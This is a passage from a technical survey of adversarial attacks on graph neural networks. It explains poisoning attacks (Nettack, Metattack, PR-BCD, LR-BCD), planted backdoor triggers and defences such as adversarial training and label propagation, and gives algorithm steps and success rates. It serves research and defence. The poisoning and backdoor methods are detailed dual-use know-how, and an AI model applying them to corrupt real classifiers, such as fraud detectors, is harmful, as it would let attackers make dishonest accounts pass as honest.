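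Researchers have acted on the memorisation argument to different degrees. Akhondzadeh and colleagues adopted it and moved their transductive results to an appendix. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), which deals with models that output a set of possible labels instead of one, accepts that the transductive test is flawed and calls the inductive one more realistic. It still uses the transductive test, as earlier work did, and leaves the inductive one to future work.

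### When a changed prediction is a mistake

All of this assumes that the right answer stays the same when an attacker changes the links. That is doubtful for a paper whose citations have all been replaced. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023), a separate paper by much the same group, examined the problem on artificial graphs for which the best possible answer can be calculated.

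They used the contextual stochastic block model, a recipe for generating random graphs:

1. Each node gets one of two classes by the toss of a coin.
2. It gets a list of features, here 21 numbers, scattered around the average for its class.
3. Each pair of nodes gets a link with probability p if their classes match and q if they differ.

With 1,000 nodes, p = 0.63% and q = 0.15%, a node has on average about three links within its class and fewer than one outside it, much as in Cora. The parameter K sets the distance between the two classes' average features, measured in standard deviations of the features. The features give almost no information about a node's class at K = 0.1 and nearly determine it at K = 5. Gosch and colleagues generated each unseen node by repeating the steps for one more node, and did this 1,000 times for each of ten training graphs per value of K.

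Because p, q and the feature distributions are known, one can calculate the more probable class of a new node from its features, its links and the classes of the other nodes. A classifier that always picks this class is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other classifier makes fewer mistakes on average. Gosch and colleagues use it as a reference and count a node's true class as changed if an attack changes its prediction for that node.

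Links affect the calculation in a simple way. Compared with no link, a link to a node of class A multiplies the odds in favour of A by

p(1 − q) / ( q(1 − p) ) ≈ 4.2

and a link to a node of class B divides them by the same number. Take a new node with three links to A and one to B, in a graph with equally large classes, and suppose that its features favour neither. The odds are 4.2 × 4.2, or about 18 to 1, for A. Two added links to B make the classes equally likely, and a third makes B 4.2 times as likely as A. Removing a link to A has exactly the same effect as adding one to B. The quickest way to change the reference answer is therefore any mixture of these two moves, and it doesn't matter which nodes of the right class the attacker picks. Gosch and colleagues prove this in general for block models in which links within a class are more common.

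They then linked each new node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the reference answer changed:

| | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy from features alone | 68.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best possible accuracy from features and links | 91.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Class changed after 1 added link | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| After 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| After 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
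| After as many as the node's degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| After degree plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row uses the budget that Zügner and colleagues set for attacks on single nodes. At K = 1, simple arithmetic roughly explains the result. If all of a node's links go to its own class, an equal number of false links cancels them, and the budget's two extra links put the odds at about 18 to 1 against that class. A typical node's features multiply the odds in favour of its class by only about 1.6, so they rarely prevent a misclassification.

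The 99.4% is the share of nodes whose class an attacker could change by spending the whole budget on links to the other class. It isn't the share of successful attacks that are illegitimate, since an attack often needs only part of its budget. A model that changes its prediction after a single false link at K = 1 is usually making a real mistake, because the reference answer stays the same for 90.9% of nodes. The result is stronger evidence that the budget is too large than that adversarial examples don't exist, and Gosch and colleagues found real ones within the same budgets.

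It is also debatable whether the reference classifier tracks the "true class". In the block model, a node gets its class before it gets any links. If an attacker links an honest account to ten fraudulent ones, the account is still honest, so it seems better to say that the attacker has faked evidence than that the class has changed. The new links are evidence of a different class only if they arose in the usual way, which the reference classifier assumes. A defender who expects false links would give them less weight. It is more natural to say that the class has changed when links partly define it, as with membership of an online community.

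### Over-robustness

The reference classifier lets us distinguish two kinds of failure, both of which require the model and the reference to agree before the attack. If the attack changes the model's answer but not the reference's, the altered graph is an adversarial example. If it changes the reference's answer but not the model's, Gosch and colleagues call the model over-robust on that graph, meaning that it failed to respond to links that should have changed its answer.

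To measure this, they count the link changes a model withstands at each test node, divide by the node's degree, and average the results. They then repeat the process, but stop counting at each node once the reference answer changes. If the first average is 80% and the second is 60%, a quarter of the model's measured robustness is over-robustness.

All the GNNs tested showed substantial over-robustness wherever links were useful for the prediction. For a GCN at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree, the share was 30.3%. This figure comes from a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. A GCN uses features but no labels at prediction time, so it treats these neighbours much like members of the target's class. The reference classifier uses their labels and counts each of them as full evidence for the other class.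 With Nettack, which picks the most damaging links, the GCN's share at the same K was only 11.4%, so the share depends on the attack used.

Part of the problem, then, is that a GCN ignores known labels when it predicts. Label propagation puts them back. It gives every labelled node its known label and every other node the GNN's predicted probabilities, stores these in a matrix Y, and repeatedly computes

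F ← αSF + (1 − α)Y

where S is the degree-normalised adjacency matrix and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a node listens to its neighbours. Each node ends up with the class that scores highest in its row of F. Adding this step to the GCN lowered over-robustness at K = 0.5 from 30.3% to 20.9%. It didn't reduce accuracy, and where links mattered it often improved robustness to real adversarial examples as well.

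Under strong attacks, ranking models by ordinary robustness agreed with ranking them by robustness that accounts for changes of class. Under weak attacks, the two rankings could differ considerably, because a model that barely uses the links gets a high score.

### Accuracy and robustness for a new node

If robustness means never changing a prediction, it conflicts with accuracy. A model whose predictions never change when links change must ignore the links, which limits it to 68.4% accuracy at K = 1, where 91.7% is possible. Gosch and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears if robustness instead means changing the prediction exactly when the reference does.

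Their theorem concerns one new node attached to a fully labelled training graph. The aim is to minimise

standard error + λ × ( λ₁ × adversarial error + λ₂ × over-robust error )

where the last two terms are the probabilities that an attacker can find an adversarial or an over-robust example, and none of the λ's is negative. The theorem assumes that the reference classifier is Bayes-optimal, that the models under consideration include a Bayes-optimal one, and that exact ties between classes have probability zero. Then every model that minimises the sum is Bayes-optimal, however much weight robustness gets.

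This is because a Bayes-optimal model gives the same answers as the reference, even under attack. Its adversarial and over-robust errors are therefore zero, and no model has a lower standard error. Any model that disagrees with it on more than a negligible set of graphs has a higher standard error, which it can't offset because its other two errors can't be below zero.

Much of this follows from the definitions, since robustness now means agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier. The proof also requires that the random process could have produced the altered graphs, because a Bayes-optimal classifier can give any answer on graphs that never occur. The block model meets this condition because it gives every set of links some probability. A bigger obstacle in practice is that the proof assumes a Bayes-optimal model is available. The optimal answer uses the neighbours' labels, which a standard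 GNN doesn't receive at prediction time, and Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs are expressive enough to compute it.

The converse of the theorem is false. A classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes-optimal answer has zero adversarial and zero over-robust error, because both definitions count only cases where the model was initially right. Robustness in this sense is therefore useful only if the classifier is also accurate.

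### What the synthetic graphs leave out

Nobody knows p, q or the feature distributions of a real network, and a real network may not follow such a model at all. The block model has two classes, and once the classes are set, each link is independent of the others. Real networks often have a few nodes with very many links, which the block model doesn't reproduce. Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated the study with a model in which well-connected nodes attract more links. They also argue that the block model captures the relevant property, which is that most nodes have so few links that a handful of changes can outweigh them.

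Their check on real data is indirect. On Cora-ML, with unseen test nodes, most of a GCN's predictions withstood more added links than the node originally had. For papers with a single link, the median prediction withstood more than ten, even though all the added links went to papers on the same wrong topic. Without a reference classifier, there is no way to tell whether this is over-robustness, as it looks, or whether a paper's words are enough to determine its topic. Gosch and colleagues offer over-robustness only as a conjecture, and only for the most robust quarter of the predictions.

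Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, raise the same limitation and consider the method hard to extend to real graphs. The common substitute is to require that the altered graph look normal overall, as Zügner and colleagues do with the degree distribution. This requirement doesn't ensure that a node's class is preserved. If i is linked to j and u to v, an attacker can replace these links with i–v and u–j. Every node keeps its degree, but the attacker can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one by repeating the swap across two classes.

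Jo and colleagues tested four such measures on Cora, covering degrees, clustering and the similarity of neighbours. For each measure, they let an attack propose four times as many links as it was allowed, then kept those that scored as least noticeable. Noticeability scores fell by 64% to 100%, while the attack's effect fell by at most two percentage points. None of the measures flagged such an attack as statistically significant until it had changed more than 10% of the links. They propose instead a model trained to score how likely each link is to be planted. This may help a defender find false links, but it doesn't measure whether a link changes a node's class, since a planted link may or may not do so however obvious it is.

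A more direct reply comes from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, who designed an attack that tries to preserve what nodes of a class have in common. They tested it on block-model graphs at K = 0.5 and counted the nodes for which the reference classifier was right both before and after the attack:

| | GCN accuracy | Reference right before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.4% | 92.4% |
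| GraD, an older attack | 59.3% | 78.3% |
| AHSG | 58.6% | 90.3% |

The GCN lost 13.1 points under GraD and the reference classifier lost 14.1, so we can't tell from these totals alone whether any of the GCN's new errors were real mistakes. Under AHSG, the GCN lost 13.8 points but the reference lost only 2.1. Changed classes can therefore explain only a small part of that damage, and an attack on these graphs can leave the reference answer almost untouched. But on Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML, Yuan and colleagues mostly attacked known nodes after training, so a defender with a copy of the original graph could undo every change.

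## Experiments in which the model is retrained on the altered graph

The library can't use its saved copy to remove false citations that an attacker added before the library made the copy and trained its model. Nettack (2018) and Metattack (2019) set the pattern for experiments on this case, and researchers still use them as standard tests. Nettack tries to make the model misclassify one chosen node, while Metattack tries to lower the model's accuracy across the whole graph.

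### Nettack

For a target t whose current topic is c₀, Zügner and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

maximise over permitted graphs Ĝ: max over c ≠ c₀ of [ ln Z\*(t, c) − ln Z\*(t, c₀) ]

where Z\* = f(Ĝ; θ\*) and θ\* minimises L(θ; Ĝ)

The bracket measures how much higher the retrained model scores a wrong topic c than c₀, and a positive value means the model no longer predicts c₀. The problem has two levels because every candidate graph has its own trained weights θ\*. On Cora-ML the target alone has 2,809 possible links, and comparing them exactly would require training the model once for each.

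Nettack avoids this with a linear surrogate, the GCN without its non-linear function σ:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and keep its weights W fixed from then on.
2. List every link change and every word change that touches an attacker node and passes two tests for noticeability.
3. Compute the surrogate's new score gap at the target for each, and find the best link change and the best word change.
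4. Make whichever of those two widens the gap more, and return to step 2 until the budget Δ runs out.
5. Train a real GNN on the resulting graph and check its prediction for the target.

The search therefore involves no retraining. Retraining happens only at step 5, which tests whether changes that fool a linear model with old weights also fool a non-linear model with new ones.

Step 3 is fast because one link changes very little in the sum behind each entry of Â². For two different nodes t and v, that entry is

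Â²(t,v) = [ a/D(t) + a/D(v) + Σ 1/D(k) ] / √( D(t) D(v) )

Here D is a node's degree plus one, a is 1 if t and v share a link and 0 otherwise, and k runs over the common neighbours of t and v. A new link between m and n raises D(m) and D(n) by one. It may also connect t to v directly, or make m or n a common neighbour of t and v. The other terms don't change, so the program updates only a few numbers, however many common neighbours there are.

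Nettack tests whether changes to links are noticeable by comparing degree distributions. In many real networks, the number of nodes with degree d falls off roughly as a power of d. Nettack fits one power law to the original degrees, one to the altered degrees and one to both together, then computes a statistic Λ that grows as the separate fits improve on the joint one. A conventional test at the 5% level would flag the change if Λ exceeded about 3.84. Zügner and colleagues set the limit at 0.004, which two samples from the same power law would exceed 95% of the time.

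For words, the test computes the probability of reaching the new word by picking a random word already in the paper, then a random word that has appeared alongside it somewhere in the collection. The new word passes if this probability is at least half the highest possible value. Suppose a paper contains just two words, a technical term that has appeared alongside 100 other words and a common one that has appeared alongside 1,000. The highest possible value is (1/100 + 1/1000)/2 = 0.0055, so a new word needs at least 0.00275. A word that has appeared only with the technical term gets 0.005 and passes, while one that has appeared only with the common word gets 0.0005 and fails. Deleting words is always allowed. Without this test, the words the attack chose most often for papers on neural networks included "david", which no paper in that class contained. With the test, they included "bayesian"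 and "inference".

### How often Nettack works

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. In each of five random splits, they used the labels of 10% of the nodes for training and those of another 10% to decide when to stop training. They then picked 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random. The budget for each target was its degree plus two. Ngo and colleagues object that this choice of targets can under-represent well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack.

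The table gives the percentage of targets that a newly trained model still classified correctly. Column Network (CLN) is another GNN. DeepWalk ignores words and learns a list of numbers for each node from random walks along the links.

| Attack | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, CLN | Cora-ML, DeepWalk | Citeseer, GCN | PolBlogs, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 82 | 88 | 93 |
| Nettack on the target itself | 1 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
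| Gradient attack on the target | 3 | 18 | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Random links to other classes | 61 | 52 | 46 | 60 | 36 |
| Nettack through five neighbours | 67 | 68 | 59 | 62 | 86 |

A direct attack with this budget almost always succeeds against a GCN, even after retraining. It also transfers to models that differ considerably from the surrogate. CLN was more robust, particularly on PolBlogs, where it classified 47% of the targets correctly.

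However, the attacks are allowed many changes. On PolBlogs the average node has 27 links, so a typical attack can make 29 changes, and linking the target to random blogs from the other political camp did more damage than following gradients. On Cora-ML the gradient attack came within two points of Nettack. Much of Nettack's success there may come from the number of changes allowed, and its careful search matters more on PolBlogs.

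Attacks through neighbours are much weaker. Here the attacker controlled five of the target's neighbours, chosen at random, and on Cora-ML the GCN still got 67% of the targets right. That is less damage than random links at the target itself caused. On PolBlogs such an attack barely affected the GCN. (For DeepWalk on PolBlogs, the paper reports 63% correct before the attack and 91% after it. An attack that improves predictions this much points to a problem with those two numbers, so they are left out here.)

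Changing links moved the surrogate's scores more than changing words did. Changing both was most effective, and on average, about three changes were enough to make the surrogate misclassify a target on Cora-ML.

### Metattack: following the weights through training

Nettack's shortcut keeps the weights fixed during the search, which rules out one kind of damage. Suppose a model adds a node's signal to its neighbours' signals and multiplies the sum by a single trained weight θ. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes one gradient descent step, with step size 0.25, on the squared error for one labelled node. This node has a signal of 1, no links and a correct score of 1. The step gives θ = 0.5, so a distant test node with a signal of 1 gets a score of 0.5, which has the right sign.

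An attacker now links the labelled node to a node with a signal of −1. The labelled node's sum falls to zero, so the training step leaves θ at 0. A second such link lowers the sum to −1, and the training step gives θ = −0.5. The test node's score becomes −0.5, so its prediction is wrong even though nothing near it has changed. With θ held fixed, the gradient of the test node's score with respect to either link is zero, so an attack that ignores training would never find these links.

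Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, built Metattack to find such links. Their idea comes from the tuning of hyperparameters, the settings such as step size that a developer chooses before training. If training is a sequence of differentiable steps, one can calculate how a small change in a setting would alter the loss at the end. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix A as the setting, and looks for changes that make the final loss worse. The result is called a meta-gradient:

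dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) × (dθ_T/dA)

L is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and θ_T stands for the weights after T training steps. The first term is the direct effect of the links on the predictions, and is all that remains with fixed weights. The second is their effect through the weights. In the example above the first term is zero and the second does all the damage. To get dθ_T/dA, one starts from zero (the initial weights don't depend on the graph) and follows every step of training:

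dθ_{t+1}/dA = dθ_t/dA − α × d/dA [ ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A) ]

where α is the step size. The last derivative covers both the direct influence of A on the training gradient and its influence through θ_t.

The attacker would like L to be the loss on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't have their labels. In the main version, the attacker trains a surrogate on the clean graph and uses its predictions as stand-in labels. The surrogate is again a linear GCN, this time with its softmax. The attack then repeats four steps:

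1. Start from new random weights and train the surrogate on the current graph, for 100 steps in the main experiments.
2. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Reverse its sign for pairs that already share a link, since the only possible change there is a deletion.
4. Add or delete the permitted link with the highest value.

The attack stops when its budget runs out. It changes only whole links, so the objection that a gradient describes tiny changes in link strength applies here too. The changes must also pass Nettack's degree test, and no node may lose its last link.

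### Loss of accuracy with 5% of the links changed

Zügner and Günnemann gave 10% of the nodes labels and allowed changes equal to 5% of the links. They used five splits, and trained each final model ten times per attack. The GCN's error rates on the unlabelled nodes were:

| Graph | Links changed (about) | No attack | DICE | Gradient without the training term | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
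| Cora-ML | 399 | 16.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 24.5% |
| Citeseer | 188 | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| PolBlogs | 836 | 6.4% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 22.5% |

DICE is a simple baseline that deletes random links within classes and adds random links between them. It uses every true label, which Metattack does not have. The next column is a more informative comparison because its attack also follows a gradient but treats the trained weights as constants. That attack had almost no effect, so Metattack's gain comes from accounting for how the weights change during training.

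The GCN misclassified 24.5% of nodes on Cora-ML, so it was still right about three quarters of the time. On Citeseer, though, changing 5% of the links made both the GCN and CLN less accurate than a classifier that ignores the links and uses only the words in each paper.

Metattack's damage usually carried over to other models. On Cora-ML, CLN's error rose from 17.3% to 20.3%, and DeepWalk's from 20.3% to 28.1%. On PolBlogs, DeepWalk's error reached 59%, worse than random guessing between two classes. On Citeseer, however, Metattack didn't raise DeepWalk's error at all, while DICE raised it by about four points. Giving Metattack the true labels of the unlabelled nodes didn't reliably make it stronger. On Cora-ML, the version with those labels raised the GCN's error only to 21.0%.

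To find out whether the damage came from the altered graph or the poisoned weights, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML and tested clean and poisoned weights on both the clean and altered graphs. With clean weights, the GCN's accuracy fell only from 85% to 83% on the altered graph. With poisoned weights, it was right only about half the time, even on the clean graph. A library that trains on poisoned data would therefore have to retrain on an older, clean copy of the graph, because loading that copy only when making predictions wouldn't repair the model.

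It is less clear why these particular links are so harmful. About 71% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML add links between classes and 15% delete links within a class, but DICE also makes these two kinds of changes and does far less damage. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GJDNet*, find that attacks on heterophilous graphs tend to add links between similar nodes instead.

Later work has mostly improved the search for links to change. According to *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024), Metattack is biased towards labelled training nodes, and reducing this bias makes it more effective against a GCN. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) uses the same meta-gradient but repeatedly makes small adjustments to all links at once instead of choosing one link at a time, which often produces stronger attacks.

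### One target or the whole graph

Nettack makes about eight changes for an average target node in Cora-ML and almost always causes the model to misclassify it. Metattack needs many more changes to have a visible effect. Changing 1% of the links, about 80, raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 17.0%, which is within the margin of uncertainty. Changing 5% of the links raised the error to 24.5%, and changing 10% raised it to 34.5%.

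Past that threshold, the global attack causes more errors per change than Nettack. The 399 changes at 5% cause roughly 200 extra errors among some 2,500 unlabelled nodes, while Nettack, at eight changes per target, would attack only about 50 nodes. Zügner and Günnemann compared the two directly on Citeseer, the smallest of the three graphs by number of links, by having Nettack make one change for each of many random targets. With 5% of the links changed, Nettack raised the GCN's error by 3.4 percentage points and Metattack by 6.1. However, the global attack doesn't target particular nodes, so its extra errors are of no use to a fraudster who wants one specific account to look honest.

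The two attacks also seem to work differently. Nettack's direct attacks were about as successful with old weights as after retraining, probably because a few changes around one unlabelled node hardly affect weights learned from hundreds of others. These attacks change the model's input about the target. Metattack mainly changes the learned weights, so testing a global attack without retraining would miss most of the damage.

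The attacks also require different amounts of control over the graph. A direct attack needs control of one node's links, while Metattack changes links anywhere in the graph, and about a fifth of its changes on Cora-ML are deletions. On a social network, an attacker with a few fake accounts can add links to them but can't delete a link between two other users.

### What the attacker must know

In the main experiments, the attacker lacks the final model but sees every node, link and feature, along with all the training labels. This is close to the most an attacker could know. However, both attacks search greedily, so a better search may find more harmful changes. Only a proof can set an upper limit on the damage, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) offers such proofs for poisoned labels and links.

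An attacker could plausibly have full knowledge of a citation network, since papers, citations and topics are public, but this is much less plausible for a social network. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) point out in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* that friendship lists are often private even where profiles are open. They describe attacks with partial knowledge of the links as largely unexplored.

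Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only part of the Cora-ML graph, trained the surrogate on that part and copied the changes into the full graph. With 10% of the graph visible, direct attacks still worked but needed more changes, while attacks through neighbours needed about 75% of the graph. But the visible part grew outwards from the target, so 10% meant the 281 or so nodes closest to it, and a two-layer GCN uses little else for its prediction. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker doesn't need to see distant parts of the graph, but it doesn't test an attacker who can't see the target's neighbours.

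In the limited-view test of Metattack, the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes, a set grown outwards from the labelled ones. Changing 10% of links raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when the attacker saw the whole graph. On Citeseer, the error barely rose, from 28.5% to 28.7%. If the 10% refers to links in the visible part, the attacker made fewer changes than with the full graph, which explains some of the gap. Even so, global poisoning seems to depend heavily on seeing most of the graph and on knowing the training labels, which the attackers had in every test.

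Graph size also limits these experiments. Metattack computes a value for every pair of nodes, and Zügner and Günnemann estimate that an ordinary graphics card can handle this for up to about 20,000 nodes. At four bytes per value, one such matrix takes 1.6 gigabytes for 20,000 nodes and about 115 gigabytes for the 169,343 nodes of OGB-arXiv. On Pubmed, which is close to the limit, they used a less demanding approximation that sums ordinary gradients during training instead of differentiating through the training process. With 5% of the links changed, it raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE. These experiments therefore don't show how well global poisoning works on a network with millions of accounts. It might be harder there, or the attack might only need better engineering. The problem is easier for single targets, and Ngo and colleagues describe SGA, a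 successor to Nettack that searches only a small subgraph around the target.

### Models that use language models to read the text

Most of these results come from models that represent a paper as a list of words. In 2026, Ma and colleagues repeated the attacks on GNNs whose features come from language models, which turn each node's full text into a list of numbers. They combined eight ways of doing this with three types of GNN and trained each combination on poisoned data. One of their four graphs contains only papers from 2023 or later, in case the older benchmarks were in the language models' training data. They still cut their two largest graphs to between 12,000 and 13,200 nodes so that the attacks would run efficiently.

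Nettack made five changes per target, on targets with more than ten links. On Cora, a GCN with word lists still classified 58.2% of these targets correctly after retraining, compared with 1% in the original experiment on Cora-ML, where the attacker could always make more changes than the target had links. With the best language-model features, accuracy on Cora was 67.6%. Both models had started at about 85%, so the difference is a gain in robustness. But with embeddings from one of OpenAI's models, the GCN lost the same share of its accuracy as it did with word lists.

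Metattack changed 20% of the links. On the recent papers, the accuracy of a GCN with word-based features fell from about 57.7% to 51.0%, and that of a GCN with the best language-model features fell from 74.5% to 71.3%. The second model was 20 points more accurate under attack, mostly because it was already 17 points more accurate without one.

Better features, like a larger K in the block model, make false links matter less, but a model that relies on text can also be attacked through that text. On Pubmed, Ma and colleagues combined Metattack's changes with an attack that paraphrases the training texts. The GCN with word-based features lost another 0.7 points, while a GCN with E5-Large features, which had been one of the most robust models, lost another 7.6.

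Language models can also take the graph as input, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) tests such models with Nettack and Metattack.

### Planted triggers

In a backdoor attack, the attacker attaches a small group of extra nodes, called a trigger, to some training nodes, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with a class the attacker has chosen. The attacker later attaches a trigger to any node they want the model to put in that class. On nodes without a trigger, the model behaves normally. *Graph Backdoor* (2020) adapted the idea to known graphs, but recent work mostly tests triggers on unseen nodes. Many versions also relabel the poisoned training nodes. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, consider this unrealistic where the owner's experts assign the labels and store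 them securely. Without relabelling, the best earlier method they tested succeeded on 68.3% of unseen Cora nodes against a GCN. Their own method, which trains the triggers to outweigh a node's real neighbours in the prediction, succeeded on 98.5%. The poisoned model's accuracy on nodes without a trigger was 83.6%, compared with 83.8% for a clean model. These success rates may not be due entirely to poisoning, because attaching well-chosen nodes can also fool a model trained on clean data.

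## Experiments on trained models that meet unseen nodes

If the library's training data is clean and its trained weights stay fixed, an attacker can only change what the model receives later, for example when new papers arrive. The library has no saved copy of these papers' citations, so a model can't do well in an experiment on them by memorising the answer.

Gosch and colleagues set out the protocol for such experiments in 2023. On the small citation graphs, they set aside a random 10% of the papers for testing and 20 papers per topic for validation. They trained the model on a graph of the remaining papers, with labels for 20 papers per topic. They then added the validation papers, which they used to decide when to stop training, and later the test papers. With the weights fixed, they attacked the links and counted the mistakes on the test papers.

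Experiments on most graphs only imitate growth, because they draw test nodes at random from a finished snapshot. In a citation graph, a test paper drawn this way has all the citations it had received by then, while a newly published paper has hardly any. Real new nodes therefore tend to have fewer links than the test nodes, which should make them easier to attack. OGB-arXiv avoids this problem because it is split by date.

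### Searching over fractional links

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), a method already common in attacks on image classifiers, to changes in links. Each pair of nodes gets a number s between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the attack flips the pair, which means adding a link if there is none and deleting it if there is one. The attack works as follows:

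1. Compute the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to every s, and move all of them a small step in the direction that does more damage.
2. If the numbers now add up to more than the budget, subtract the same amount μ from each and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. Choose μ so that the total equals the budget.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Then treat each s as a probability, draw several random sets of whole flips, discard those over budget and keep the most damaging one.

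Suppose the budget is one flip, and three pairs have reached 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Subtracting μ = 0.3 and setting the negative result to 0 gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 1. A random draw then flips only the first pair 36% of the time and only the second 16% of the time. It flips both 24% of the time, which is over budget.

PGD adjusts the values for all links at once, so each gradient reflects the other partial changes. A greedy attack changes one whole link at a time and can't undo the change. But PGD's intermediate graphs have fractional links, which don't exist in real graphs, and sampling whole links at the end can weaken the attack.

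Like Metattack, PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) report in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that such an attack takes around 20 gigabytes of memory on Pubmed. Their alternative, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on only a random block of pairs at a time. It takes the same gradient and projection steps within the block, keeps the pairs whose numbers stay above zero, and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half of the block is above zero, it replaces the half with the lowest numbers. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs and fine-tunes the numbers for the pairs it has.

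PR-BCD's memory use grows with the size of the block rather than with the square of the number of nodes. On Cora-ML, with 10% of the links changed, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while PGD reduced it to 66.2%. On OGB-arXiv, training a model and attacking it took less than two minutes in total. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links reduced accuracy to below 60%, the level of a network that ignores links.

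The search misses most of the node pairs in a large graph. Gosch and colleagues used blocks of 3 million pairs on OGB-arXiv and drew new pairs for 400 rounds. Even if every round had replaced the whole block, the attack would have covered at most 1.2 billion of the graph's 14.3 billion pairs, or 8%. The attack can still work because it needs only harmful links, not the most harmful ones, but Geisler and colleagues found that block size matters more on larger graphs.

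### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

The attacker wants to cause as many mistakes as possible, but the number of mistakes has no useful gradient. Most earlier attacks on whole graphs instead maximised cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises. This loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

In a graph with two classes, a model might assign the correct class a probability of 0.55 for one node and 0.01 for another. Lowering the first probability to 0.45 creates a new mistake and raises cross-entropy by 0.2. Lowering the second to 0.001 raises cross-entropy by 2.3, but the model had already misclassified that node. An attack guided by cross-entropy therefore selects the second change, even though it adds no mistakes. Geisler and colleagues observed this on Pubmed, where the attack used much of its budget on nodes that the model had already misclassified.

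They replaced cross-entropy with the tanh margin,

tanh( highest score of a wrong class − score of the correct class )

where the scores are those before the softmax. The tanh function is steep around zero and flat far away from it, so nodes near the decision boundary count most. In the example, the first change now raises the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.0002.

Geisler and colleagues also tested a masked cross-entropy that counts only correctly classified nodes. In a greedy attack on Pubmed, it lowered accuracy about twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy did, but it hardly helped in PGD. Once a node is misclassified, it stops contributing to the gradient, so the next projection shrinks the changes that caused the misclassification and may reverse it. The tanh margin keeps pushing the node a little past the decision boundary, so it stays misclassified after the projection.

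### A limit for each node

PR-BCD has only a global budget. In Gosch and colleagues' experiments on unseen nodes, this budget is a percentage of half the attacked nodes' total degree, so a 5% budget is far smaller than 5% of all the links in the graph. The roughly 281 test papers in Cora-ML average 5.68 links each, so 5% allows about 40 changes and 25% about 200.

That is less than one change per test paper, but an attacker can still change most of a paper's neighbourhood by concentrating on papers with few links. When Gosch and colleagues ran PR-BCD with budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the papers whose predicted class changed had received more changes than they had links. Their block-model study suggests that changes on this scale often alter the correct class as well.

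Locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD) also limits the number of link changes each node can take part in to half the node's degree, rounded down. A paper with two or three links can therefore take part in one change, and a paper with one link can't take part in any. On OGB-arXiv, the limit is a quarter of the degree.

LR-BCD differs from PR-BCD only in its projection. Finding the nearest point that satisfies thousands of limits at once is hard, so LR-BCD goes through the node pairs from the highest number to the lowest. It accepts a pair in full if the global budget and both nodes' limits allow it, and otherwise accepts whatever fraction still fits. Suppose a paper has a limit of one change, and its two best candidate links have the numbers 0.9 and 0.8. The first keeps its 0.9 and the second is cut to the remaining 0.1. With the local limits switched off, this greedy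 method did about as much damage as PR-BCD, so the simpler projection seems to weaken the attack only slightly.

With 25% of the links changed on Cora-ML, the accuracy of a normally trained GCN fell from 82.5% to 38.0% under PR-BCD and to 48.5% under LR-BCD, which limits the changes to each paper to half its number of links. Heavier changes to individual papers' links therefore explain part of the damage under PR-BCD, but most of it remains with the limit in place.

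### Training against the attack

Gosch and colleagues also tested adversarial training on unseen nodes. After ten rounds of ordinary training, they began each update with a short attack on the current model, which could change 20% of the links, and then trained on the altered graph. They combined adversarial training with self-training, which is harmless here because the pseudo-labels cover only nodes in the training graph.

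The method needs a model that can adapt how it uses links, such as GPRGNN, whose trained mixing weights here cover up to ten steps. Gosch and colleagues call the adversarially trained version "robust diffusion". The table gives accuracy on unseen nodes, first without an attack and then with LR-BCD changing 25% of the links. Each attack was adaptive, meaning it used the gradients of the model under test.

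| Graph | GCN, normal training | GPRGNN, normal training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5% → 48.5% | 83.5% → 57.0% | 83.3% → 74.4% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% → 45.3% | 74.2% → 50.8% | 73.7% → 70.1% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% → 52.8% | 78.8% → 54.0% | 80.5% → 74.7% |
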